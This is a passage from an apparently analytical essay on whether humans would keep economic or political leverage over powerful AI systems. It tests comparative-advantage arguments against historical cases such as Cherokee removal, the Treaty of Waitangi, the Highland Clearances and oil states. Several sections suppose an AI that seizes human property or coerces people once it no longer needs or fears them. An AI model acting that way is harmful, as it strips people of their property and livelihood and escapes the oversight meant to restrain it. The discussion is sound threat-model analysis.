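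Salib and Goldstein add that human services might even grow as a share of the economy. When factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufactured goods became cheaper and their share of spending fell, leaving more for services that took as many hours of work as before. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It would help people only if customers did not readily switch to services that AI could provide cheaply.

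People would also need money to pay for these services. Suppose a town of 1,000 people buys food, power and materials worth $5 million a year from companies that AI runs. The townspeople can't raise that money by paying each other for haircuts and concerts, because those payments bring no new money into the town. Somebody in the town must sell something to outsiders, own property that pays an income, or receive public support.

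Salib and Goldstein hope that a human economy would flourish alongside trade with AI, because people could not afford to hire AI for many jobs and would hire each other instead. That is plausible while AI is expensive. Such an economy would make people better off, but it would not give them leverage over AI, because AI would lose nothing if people withheld services that only other people use.

For this trade to continue, AIs would need to be among the customers for human work. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people perform certain tasks. The AIs would then have a reason to keep those people alive, but that reason would depend on tastes that people might not be able to influence. The preference might also protect only a few people, and an AI strong enough to ignore the law might force them to do the work instead of paying them.

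### Trading and taking

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can usually gain by trading instead of each working alone, but it does not compare trading with taking the other party's property. Alice hires Betty because that is cheaper than doing the taxes herself, and the example leaves out the possibility that Alice could take Betty's house.

Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing to offer, the AI's best strategy would again be to seize what they own. Trade in resources can postpone this. If an AI can make better use of a field than its owner can, both gain from a sale, and a war might ruin the field. But Salib and Goldstein concede that this reason for peace ends once the resources have changed hands. The owner could rent out the field instead of selling it, but the AI would then save money every year by keeping the field and not paying the rent.

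Suppose Dana maintains an AI's servers. Her work saves the AI $300 of computing a year and it pays her $200, so it gains $100. It also rents a field from her for $4,000 a year. If it took the field, it would save the rent and lose at most the $100 it gains from her work. That would leave it at least $3,900 a year better off, unless taking the field led to a fight, a penalty or some other loss. In the repeated game between the baron and the merchants, the baron held back because robbery would cost him more than half his income, whereas the AI would lose only $100 a year if Dana refused to work.

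Higher wages would not make Dana safer. If employers competed for her until she earned the full $300, the AI would lose nothing if she left. The same is true in Restrepo's model, where competition ensures that people receive everything their work adds. His equations imply that, in the long run, the owners of computing would earn the same income if there were no people at all. He does not discuss seizure, and his model assumes that everyone respects property.

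Comparative advantage therefore guarantees only that some exchange will benefit both sides, provided they leave each other's property alone, their opportunity costs differ and transaction costs are low enough. People might earn a good living from this trade for a long time, especially while chips are scarce and energy is plentiful. But the wage could be too low to live on, and even a good wage would not give an AI a reason to leave Dana's field alone.

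## What happened when a stronger party no longer feared a weaker one?

Once an AI no longer needed Dana, she would have no leverage to make it leave her field alone. Native nations in North America and Māori in New Zealand were once in roughly her position. They made agreements with governments that feared or needed them, and those governments then grew much stronger. Both sides were human, so we can't infer from these cases how an AI would behave, but they do help us understand how long rules last after the fear behind them is gone and what eventually makes them fail.

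### The Great Lakes, 1650–1815

Around the Great Lakes, French traders and officials lived for generations among Algonquian-speaking peoples whom they could not conquer. *The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes the customs the two sides invented together, often by misunderstanding each other. After a killing, the French wanted to execute the killer, while Algonquians expected his relatives to make up for the death with gifts or captives. By the eighteenth century, a killer's people would sometimes hand him over on the understanding that the French governor would pardon him.

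In a 2011 preface, White writes that such an arrangement needed two sides roughly balanced in power, each wanting something the other had and neither able to raise enough force to get its way. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, highlights White's remark that whites there could "neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". He suspects that the idea fits few other places, because such a balance is rare.

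The arrangement broke down in stages. France gave up the region in 1763, and Britain stopped backing its Native allies after the War of 1812. White writes that the end came when Native people lost the power to force whites to accommodate them. But mutual need was disappearing too. The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, points out that the French depended on Native trappers for furs, whereas British colonists wanted to farm the land where Native people hunted. The Americans who came next were mostly farmers as well. Because fear and need declined together, we can't tell from this case which had mattered more.

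### Why the United States paid for land

The United States bought most of its land from Native nations by treaty. Felix Cohen, who founded the academic study of American Indian law, took this as evidence of the country's good character. By the end of the eighteenth century, he wrote, Americans east of the Mississippi outnumbered Native people there by at least 20 to 1, and the country had an army of veterans. The United States still went on paying for land. If Cohen was right, a stronger party followed the rules for decades when it didn't have to.

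Kades argues that the government bought Native land because fighting for it cost more. In King Philip's War, a Native uprising in New England in the 1670s, Plymouth Colony lost one in twelve of its adult men, and more than half its towns were damaged or destroyed. In 1763 Great Lakes nations killed or captured some 2,000 settlers and traders. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that purchase would get the land "at less expense" than war, and his secretary of war, Henry Knox, made the same comparison in 1790. The two sides still had rough parity in the sense that matters here, because Native people were expensive to overpower even when outnumbered 20 to 1.

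Kades describes how American negotiators kept the price of Native land down with bribes, bluffs and threats, and how settlers weakened Native nations by spreading disease and killing the game they lived on. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire Native land, which prevented rival buyers from bidding up the price. Adams (2020) notes that scholars still disagree about whether the decision gave Native title a firm legal basis or served as an instrument of empire, though it could have done both.

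Suppose a tract of land is worth $100,000 to both a Native nation and the United States, and a war over it would cost each side $10,000. If the nation has a 30% chance of winning, it can expect $20,000 from fighting and won't sell for less. The United States can expect $60,000 from fighting, so it will pay up to $40,000. Then settlers drive off the game and bring smallpox, and the nation's chance of winning drops to 10%. It can now expect nothing from fighting, and the United States will pay no more than $20,000. Both cases would appear in the historical record as a treaty without a battle.

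*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models land negotiations between settlers and an Indigenous group. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the group chooses how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and war follows if the group refuses it. Settlers use violence before the negotiation to pay less. They are less likely to seize land outright from a group that depends on their economy, because such a group values payment more and will accept less for its land. A weaker party's dependence can therefore preserve peace while worsening its terms. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the price of land.

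These findings weaken Cohen's argument. The treaties do show that open war was unattractive, but many sellers were choosing between a low price and something worse.

### Who paid for the fighting

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) is the best-known economic account of the change from buying land to fighting for it. It treats each land dispute as a choice between negotiation and force. As in Salib and Goldstein's example of a destructive war, both sides would normally prefer a bargain. Fighting becomes more likely when it would bring smaller losses, when bargaining gets harder, or when the two sides disagree about who would win.

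They then compared the number of treaties with the number of battles over time. According to a summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

Part of their explanation is that settlers became able to shift the burden of fighting to others. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Once the country had a large standing army, settlers could lobby the federal government to fight for them. The army had its own reasons to agree, since wars justified its budget and helped officers win promotion.

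If a raid would win a frontier town land worth $30,000 but cost it $50,000 in militia pay, lost work and burnt farms, the town would rather negotiate. But if federal taxpayers cover $45,000 of the cost, the town pays only $5,000 and has good reason to demand a raid, even though the country as a whole loses $20,000. In the baron's calculation, *F* was what a robbery would cost the robber. Here, federal money lowers *F* for the people who want the land, even though their victims are no weaker.

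The evidence fits this explanation only loosely. Summaries of the study place the turning point at different dates. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* ends the peaceful period in about 1830, well before the Mexican War of the 1840s, when the standing army began according to Reason's summary. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* puts the decisive growth of the army after the Civil War and adds another cause. Eastern nations were mostly farmers with clear claims to land, whereas many Plains nations followed the bison, so it was harder to establish who could sell which land. The frontier reached the Plains at about the time the army grew, so a simple count can't separate the two causes.

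Kades also objects to classifying dealings as either raid or trade, because most fell somewhere between the two. Anderson and McChesney count a treaty that a nation signed under threat as a trade. Their figures are therefore fairly good evidence of when open fighting increased, but they are a poor measure of when the stronger side stopped respecting the weaker side's rights.

### The Cherokees go to court

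In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not ceded. The Cherokees took up American-style farming, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper partly in their own language. By then they could no longer turn to a European power for help, because Britain had stopped supporting Native allies and Spain had given up Florida. In 1828 Georgia began extending its laws over their territory, and prospectors found gold there at about the same time. Georgia barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people, and in 1832 it distributed their land to white citizens by lottery. This was a carve-out from property law, which still protected white Georgians.

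Georgia also imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land and that his conviction was void. Georgia kept him in prison until its governor pardoned him the following year. President Andrew Jackson wrote that the Court could not make Georgia obey, though he probably never made the remark often attributed to him, that the chief justice should enforce his own decision.

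In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away the nation's land without its authority. The Senate approved their treaty by one vote more than the required two-thirds. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838 and forced them west. About 16,000 people made the journey, and perhaps 4,000 died.

The Cherokees had lost most of their military leverage, which made removal possible, but removal also depended on politics in Washington. Jackson wanted to avoid a quarrel with Georgia while South Carolina was threatening to defy federal tariffs. Congress was deeply divided. The House passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by 102 votes to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides.

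### The end of treaty-making

In 1871 Congress declared that the United States would make no more treaties with Native nations. According to EBSCO's *Native America-White Relations—U.S., 1831-1870*, by the late 1860s officials had largely stopped regarding tribes as distinct entities that deserved treaties. Members of the House were also tired of having to fund treaties that only the Senate could vote on. The government kept negotiating with tribes after 1871 but put the agreements to both chambers. Existing treaties remained in force.

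In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with the Kiowas and Comanches. In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge (1867), the United States had promised them that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. The army broke the tribes' resistance in 1874–75. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale, and the Kiowas said the interpreters had deceived them. The Interior Department admitted that there were too few signatures, but Congress approved the sale in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, and the Court refused to examine the allegations of fraud.

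On a less sinister reading of that decision, the Kiowas were subject to much the same legal rule as France or China would have been, because American courts had already let Congress override treaties with foreign countries by passing a later law. But France could answer a broken treaty with tariffs or warships, and by 1903 the Kiowas could do very little.

The Sioux lost their land faster. In 1868, after a war in which they forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail through their territory, the United States promised them the Black Hills under the same three-quarters rule. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. In 1877, shortly after the army overcame most Sioux resistance, Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men.

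### New Zealand after Waitangi

British officials and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840, when about 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 well-armed Māori. In the English version, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and the Crown guaranteed them possession of their land. The Māori version left the chiefs much more authority, and the two sides have argued about the difference ever since. At first the colony's judges took the guarantee seriously. In *R v Symonds* (1847), they held that in peacetime the Crown could acquire Māori land only with the owners' free consent.

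By about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, a fertile region where many Māori supported a Māori king. The colonial parliament passed a law to confiscate the land of "rebels", and the government took about 1.2 million hectares, including land owned by people who had not fought. It later returned or paid for some of the land.

In 1877 the Māori politician Wi Parata sued to recover land that his people had given to the Anglican Church for a school it never built. Chief Justice James Prendergast rejected the claim. He called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity" as an agreement to cede sovereignty, and held that courts could not question the Crown's dealings over Māori land. Judges in London later criticised his reasoning, but New Zealand's parliament barred most such claims by statute.

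Anderson and McChesney's account of who pays for a war seems to explain the timing of this one better than the idea that the treaty failed because the settlers had grown strong and Māori had become harmless. British taxpayers paid for most of the imperial troops, while colonists stood to get the land. Māori were still a serious opponent. The war took more than 10,000 troops, and in 1864 a small Māori force at Gate Pā drove back a much larger British one. Officials at the time gave a different reason for the war, saying they were defending the Crown's authority against the Māori king, whose followers were trying to stop land sales.

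### The United States and Nicaragua in court

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, accusing it of helping to mine Nicaragua's harbours and of arming rebels known as the Contras. The United States had accepted the court's general authority in 1946, with some exceptions, and had promised to give six months' notice before withdrawing. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the American government announced that it would no longer accept the court's authority over disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect.

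The judges decided they could hear the case anyway. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and gave notice that October that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the claim in 1991.

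Unlike the Athenian envoys at Melos, the Americans argued that the law was on their side, but the result did not depend on the argument. The case also fits poorly here because the balance of power between the two countries had hardly changed. The United States could have ignored a judgment for Nicaragua just as easily in 1946, but the rule had since come to interfere with something the American government badly wanted to do. In October 1984 judges of the same court drew a maritime boundary that gave Canada part of a rich fishing ground claimed by the United States, and the United States accepted the boundary.

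### Why some rules lasted longer than others

The time between the loss of leverage and the breach varies a good deal:

| Rule | Loss of leverage | Breach | Gap | What the stronger side wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee land guarantee, 1791 | About 1815, when European backing ended | Georgia's laws, 1828–30 | About 15 years | Cotton land and gold |
| Medicine Lodge treaty, 1867 | Military defeat, 1875 | Act of Congress, 1900 | 25 years | Farms for settlers |
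| Sioux treaty, 1868 | Military defeat, 1876–77 | Seizure of the Black Hills, 1877 | Under a year | Gold |
| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840 | Settlers in the majority, about 1858 | Confiscation, 1863 | About 5 years | Farmland and an end to the Māori king |
| US acceptance of the world court, 1946 | None: the United States was always far stronger | Walkout, 1985 | Not applicable | A free hand in Central America |

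(The dates in the second column are rough. Leverage usually faded over decades, and the Sioux and Māori still had some when the breach came.)

The gaps depend less on how weak the victims were than on when somebody wanted what they had. The Kiowas were as defenceless in 1880 as in 1900, but in 1880 few settlers were demanding their reservation. When a weaker party loses its leverage, the rule protecting it seems to become easier to break but to hold until someone has a motive to break it. This bears on the dispute between Barnett and Mohseni about whether powerful AIs would have a use for what people own. If these cases are any guide, a long period in which AIs left human property alone would not show that it was safe, because they might have left it alone only because nothing had yet made it worth taking.

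### Did taking everything pay?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people overstate how often conquerors take everything and how often they benefit from doing so. He also argues, more broadly, that AIs that own property would want to keep property safe in general. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native nations with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted them to adopt intensive farming, which needs much less land than hunting, and then give up the land they no longer needed. Assadi says this was working with the Cherokees until white settlers invaded their land and Jackson broke the agreements. He attributes Jackson's decision to racist ideology and to the government's inability to keep settlers out. He also thinks it was a damaging mistake, because other Native nations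 saw that American promises were worthless and fought harder.

Removal was expensive. Access Genealogy lists 5,200 American soldiers in the war for the old Northwest in the 1790s and 41,122 in the Florida war of the 1830s, which the government fought largely to remove the Seminoles. But most of the people who gained from removal were not the ones who paid for it. A Georgian who won a Cherokee farm in the lottery profited however much the Florida war cost the Treasury. Assadi may therefore be right that removal was irrational for the country, but it could still happen because the people who pressed for it profited. An AI that could leave others with the cost of a seizure would have the same incentive.

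In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi describes Jefferson's alternative as a semi-coerced sale that might have left Native nations with about a tenth of their land. He accepts that it was economically rational, though he does not call it just. A conqueror acting rationally could therefore still take about nine-tenths of the land. The Native nations might even have ended up richer than before, as Jefferson expected, if modern farming had made the remaining tenth productive enough. Assadi's objection is much stronger against a prediction that the weak will be exterminated than against a prediction that they will lose most of what they own.

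British India is better evidence for Assadi's view. He notes that Britain did not confiscate all Indian property and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In the interview he cites Hyderabad, whose rulers lost their position to independent India, not Britain. He adds that the Spanish gave members of the Aztec royal family noble status because Mexico was easier to run with their help, and that an adviser talked the Mongols out of turning northern China into pasture by pointing out that they could tax its people. In all of these examples, the conquerors still had a use for the people they conquered.

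Fear also affected how Britain treated India's princes. Between 1848 and 1856, when British power looked secure, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed a series of Indian states, some because their rulers had died without a natural heir. These annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' treaties, and Britain mostly left their states in place until it withdrew in 1947. The British had relearned that breaking such treaties was dangerous and had also seen that loyal princes made useful allies.

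Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation was rational for the people who carried it out. British colonists arrived in 1803 and wanted the Aboriginal people's hunting grounds for sheep. After years of fighting, the colonial government removed about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Assadi attributes this outcome to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared system of property, and the lack of any Aboriginal authority the colonists could have negotiated with.

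The last of these reasons is doubtful. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the Aboriginal bands and persuaded most of the survivors to come in. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they came in return for promises, including one that they could go back to their own country, and that the government then broke those promises. The Tasmanians also did not die out completely. Thousands of people today trace their descent from them, many through Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

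Assadi concludes from these cases that AIs would be more likely to expropriate people if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. He expects much less danger if many kinds of AI join human institutions gradually. Tasmania fits that view, but the Cherokee case doesn't, because Georgia singled out the Cherokees even after they had spent decades adopting American farming, government and law. Shared institutions may make it harder to single out a group in this way, but they weren't enough to prevent it in Georgia.

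### Rules that came back

Some broken promises have regained force long after the weaker side lost the means to fight for them. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the reservation the United States had promised the Creek Nation in the 1830s still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Oklahoma could therefore no longer prosecute Native people for major crimes on the reservation, which includes much of Tulsa. The state opposed the ruling, and the federal government had argued on the state's side, but both complied.

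The comparison with *Worcester* suggests that military strength does not decide whether a state obeys a court ruling. The Cherokees of 1832 were better able to fight than the Creeks of 2020. Both won in the same court against a hostile state, but only Oklahoma obeyed. The Creeks had other kinds of leverage, since they could vote and their nation was a large employer. The bigger difference was probably that Georgia had defied a federal court and the president had let it, while Oklahoma had no hope of doing the same.

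The law bound Oklahoma, which was stronger than the Creeks, because other Americans would have enforced the ruling. The Creeks' position was like that of Dov, the bedridden neighbour who gets help because the farmers have leverage over each other, and it is fragile in the same way. The judges in *McGirt* accepted that Congress could still abolish the reservation, and they cited *Lone Wolf* for Congress's power to break its promises. In 2022 the Court, again by five votes to four, let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people who commit crimes against Native people on reservations.

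In New Zealand the change came from parliament. The Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975 set up a tribunal to hear Māori complaints that the Crown had breached the treaty, and from 1985 it could consider breaches going back to 1840. The government has since apologised to many tribes and paid them substantial sums, though these are a small fraction of what they lost. Most of the tribunal's findings are only recommendations. When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2003 that Māori could go to court to claim customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed, parliament passed a law within 18 months to prevent it. (A later government repealed that law and allowed more limited claims.)

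Māori could not have forced any of this on the country, but they had votes, reserved seats in parliament and a protest movement that marched the length of the North Island in 1975. These gave them leverage only because most New Zealanders accepted that Māori votes and protests should count. A government that no longer cared about elections could have ignored the marchers.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the clearest case of a strong party acting on its values. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that over 60 years Britain lost nearly 2% of its national income annually and about 5,000 lives. The Africans on the slave ships had nothing to offer Britain and no way to threaten it. Once Britain had given up the trade, it had a commercial reason to stop its competitors,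 but Kaufmann and Pape judge that such gains were much smaller than the costs. They attribute the campaign to a religious movement whose support British governments needed to stay in power.

No one legally compelled Britain to suppress the slave trade, and the law sometimes obstructed the campaign. In 1817 a British judge ruled that the navy had no right to search a French slave ship in peacetime. In 1850 British warships violated Brazil's sovereignty by entering its ports to seize slave ships. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a strong party may make large sacrifices for people who have no power over it, but it is no evidence that law can bind such a party. Britain's concern for the powerless was also very selective, since its troops invaded the Waikato while its navy was still chasing slave ships.

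Critics of the slave trade could shape British policy because they were British voters, and the judges in *McGirt* were part of the government they restrained. If AI systems no longer needed or feared people, people would likewise need defenders with some influence among the AIs.

### The risk of choosing cases by their outcome

Examples of powerful countries breaking treaties are easy to find, but they cannot show that powerful countries always do so, because they leave out the treaties that were kept. To test this properly, we would have to list agreements before knowing how they ended, then compare how often they failed when one side later became far stronger and when neither did. If 60 out of 100 failed in the first group and 55 out of 100 in the second, the change in power would explain very little.

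The cases here don't meet that standard. Most are famous because they ended in dispossession or a dramatic lawsuit. They also share features that have nothing to do with the balance of force, such as racism, mass migration and demand for land. The examples on the other side are just as selective. People remember *McGirt* and the slave-trade campaign because they were surprising.

The conclusion also depends on the end date chosen. New Zealand's treaty would count as dead in a study that stopped in 1877, but as partly revived in one that stopped in 1995, when Queen Elizabeth II signed an apology to the Waikato people in person. The Black Hills are harder to classify. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the taking of the land in 1877, but they have refused the money because they want the land back.

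Agreements that last attract much less attention. In 1817, two years after White's middle ground ended, Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. The agreement is still in force, although Britain's power in North America later faded and Canada, which inherited the agreement, has about an eighth of the American population. The United States had good reason to fear the British navy in 1817. It has long had no comparable reason to fear Canada, though it still gains a great deal from trade with Canada.

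## What happened when rulers and employers no longer needed people's work or taxes?

The United States wanted the Cherokees' and Kiowas' land and had little use for their labour. By contrast, Highland chiefs, cotton planters and the rulers of oil states could already overpower the people under them, but their need for those people's work, taxes or military service changed.

### The Highland Clearances

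Until the eighteenth century, a Scottish Highland chief's standing depended largely on how many men would fight for him. He let land to his clansmen through middlemen called tacksmen, protected the clan from its neighbours and often postponed their rent in a bad year. The clansmen gave him military service and paid much of their rent in produce.

They believed this gave them a lasting right to live on the clan's land, known in Gaelic as *dùthchas*. Scottish law never recognised this right, and the custom lasted as long as chiefs wanted men more than money. Most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year, so a landlord could evict them with a writ from the local sheriff court (Devine 1987).

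In 1746 the British army defeated a rebellion that many clans had joined. Parliament then disarmed the Highlanders and abolished the chiefs' private courts. The English writer Samuel Johnson toured the region in 1773 and thought the chiefs were already turning from patriarchs into "rapacious landlords". He wrote that, without their armed followers, they "expect more rent, as they have less homage". If a tenant refused to pay, the chief ejected him and let the land to a stranger with more livestock.

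Over the next century, landlords removed many thousands of people, mostly to make room for sheep. Farmers estimated that they needed one shepherd for every 600 sheep. The county of Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. At that ratio, 130,000 sheep would have needed fewer than 220 shepherds. Between about 1810 and 1825, landowners there moved 8,000 to 9,000 people from the interior to the coast.

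The dates suggest that Highland chiefs did not turn on their tenants as soon as they stopped needing soldiers. Devine dates the major changes to two decades or more after the rebellion, and he gives more weight to the growing demand for Highland goods from British towns. Richards (2007), in *Debating the Highland Clearances*, describes research showing that many chiefs had begun to run their estates for profit long before 1746. The Argyll estates were displacing tacksmen by 1737. As with the Kiowa reservation, people seem to have kept their land until somebody had a more profitable use for it.

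The period when Highland landlords found new uses for people is better evidence about need. From the 1760s, estates on the west coast burned seaweed to make kelp, an alkali used in making soap and glass. By 1815 this work employed 25,000 to 30,000 people. Landlords also raised regiments for the British army by promising land in return for service, and as many as 85,000 Highlanders may have served between 1756 and 1815. In those years some landlords tried hard to stop people leaving, and they lobbied for an 1803 law that made the voyage to America more expensive. But they did not treat the people they kept especially well. They gave kelp workers plots too small to live on, so families had to keep making kelp.

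After 1815, cheaper sources of alkali ruined the kelp trade. The price of kelp in Liverpool fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to under £4 in 1828. Landlords feared having to feed people whose work they could not sell, and many began to pay for them to emigrate. During the potato famine of 1846–56, landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people to leave, often when the only alternative was eviction with nothing. The landlords' legal powers and the balance of force had hardly changed since landlords had tried to keep people from leaving. The most obvious difference is that they no longer needed the workers.

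Richards thinks that historians give too little weight to population growth. The population of the north and west roughly doubled between 1755 and 1841, so landlords would have needed each family less even if kelp had kept its price. But Devine's comparison of regions suggests that demand for labour also mattered. Sheep farms offered hardly any jobs, but in the south and east landlords combined small farms into larger ones that grew crops and needed labourers, and many evicted families found work nearby.

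A few landlords kept their people anyway. Johnson reported that only one man had left the island of Raasay and that nobody wanted to leave Coll. Richards cites a later account in which Coll's owner gave up a lot of rent because he could not bring himself to evict three or four hundred people he had no use for. But Raasay's islanders had relied on the feelings of one family, and in the 1840s debt forced that family to sell the island. The new owner, George Rainy, cleared about a dozen of its settlements.

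The evictions were mostly legal. The courts kept working normally, and it was the landlords who used them. So people can lose nearly everything without anyone breaking the law if their protection was a custom that suited the stronger side.

In 1886 Parliament gave crofters, the small tenants who remained, a secure right to their land. Devine attributes this partly to public sympathy. The crofters had also organised rent strikes, and Parliament had recently given many of them the vote, so politicians now needed their support even though landlords needed them no more than before.

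### Cotton planters and their workers

After the American Civil War, cotton planters in the South relied on tenants and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot and gave the owner part of the crop. Southern states prevented most Black people from voting, and courts rarely treated them fairly, so a Black family in trouble needed a white patron.

Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, describe paternalism as an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged faithful service for goods they could not easily buy. Their later book, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), lists medical care, credit, housing, firewood, help in old age and speaking to the sheriff on a worker's behalf, and particularly emphasizes protection from violence. Planters were protecting workers from dangers that came partly from a system their own class had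 helped to build.

A planter with 20 tenant families might spend $60 a year per family on doctor's bills and legal troubles. If their loyalty saved him $100 per family on overseers and replacing people who left, he would gain $40 from each. Once a machine picked his cotton, he might need only three families to drive and repair it. Helping the other 17 would cost him $60 each and bring him nothing.

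The same reasoning explains why planters might oppose government welfare while they still needed workers. A tenant with a federal pension would have less reason to stay loyal to a landlord who promised to look after him. In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), Alston and Ferrie argue that southern legislators resisted the early welfare state in the 1930s to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. The Social Security Act of 1935 did exclude farm workers from old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, though some historians think the main reason was the difficulty of collecting payroll taxes from farms.

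Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Alston and Ferrie argue that mechanisation left planters with no reason to offer workers paternalistic support or to block substitutes for it. *Better Opportunities* summarises them as arguing that the southern landed elite stopped blocking federal welfare only when it no longer wanted a pool of cheap field labour. Congress passed the Food Stamp Act in 1964 and created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965.

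The timing only partly fits this account. A review from the Independent Institute raises the question of why some parts of paternalism stopped being worth protecting before the cotton picker was in wide use. For instance, Congress extended old-age pensions to regularly employed farm workers in 1950, when people still picked nearly all the cotton by hand. According to the review, a better fit is the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency founded in 1937 that lent money to struggling tenants and pressed for fairer contracts. Planters and their representatives fought it, and Congress abolished it in 1946, while planters still wanted those tenants.

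Heinicke and Grove also cite the economic historian Gavin Wright, who thinks federal farm programmes displaced the tenants. From 1933 the government paid planters to grow less cotton, so planters needed fewer tenants well before they had machines. This explanation still fits the idea that people lose protection as they become less needed, but it makes machines less important. Black workers had also been leaving the South since early in the century, and more left after 1940. Their departure gave planters a reason to mechanise, so mechanisation was partly a result of workers leaving as well as a cause.

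Not everyone ended up worse off. Black southerners lost the planters' patronage at about the time the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 made it less necessary. Many of those who had moved north earned more than they could have in the cotton fields. Others stayed behind without work or help, and in 1967 visiting doctors reported widespread hunger among children in Mississippi. How well people did depended on whether they had somewhere to go and whether the federal government replaced what the planters had withdrawn.

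### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from selling natural resources, usually abroad, instead of taxing its people. Suppose two governments each spend $10 billion a year. One raises all of it by taxing five million workers $2,000 each. The other receives $9 billion from oilfields that employ 20,000 people and raises the rest in taxes. If everyone outside the oilfields stopped working, the first government would lose all its income, but the second would lose only a tenth. The second government also earns little from educating its people, because a better-educated population would not produce more oil.

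In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those with larger oil exports relative to their economies tended to be less democratic five years later, even after he adjusted for income and other differences. He considered three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may weaken demands for a say in government. Oil money can pay for soldiers and police. And a country may grow rich from oil without the education and varied jobs that help people elsewhere to organise.

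Ross measured oil exports as a share of the economy, so bad government could make a country look more dependent on oil by keeping its economy small. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has an economy of $100 billion and the other, badly run, has an economy of $20 billion, the second looks five times as dependent. Later studies mostly used oil income per person, which avoids this problem.

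Comparing countries is also difficult because they differ in many ways besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), using data on 168 countries that went back as far as 1800. They found that increases in resource income did not make countries more authoritarian over the long run, and if anything made them less so. Venezuela, for example, was already a dictatorship before it exported much oil, and it became a democracy in 1958, when it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

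Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in their reply, "The Big Oil Change" (2014). They agreed that there may have been no curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and then governments nationalised the industry. Although turning points are easy to find in data if one looks for them, this one comes when the rentier theory would predict it, since oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler receives the money.

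Kevin Tsui (2011) studied the amount of oil countries discovered, which depends more on geology than on government. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy three decades later. Few countries have close to that much oil. Anar Ahmadov's (2014) meta-analysis of many earlier studies found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied with region and institutions.

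Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found that oil helps dictatorships last mainly by protecting them from rival would-be dictators, and that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises. So there is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker.

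A dictator who doesn't need taxpayers may still look after them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series on AI, cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

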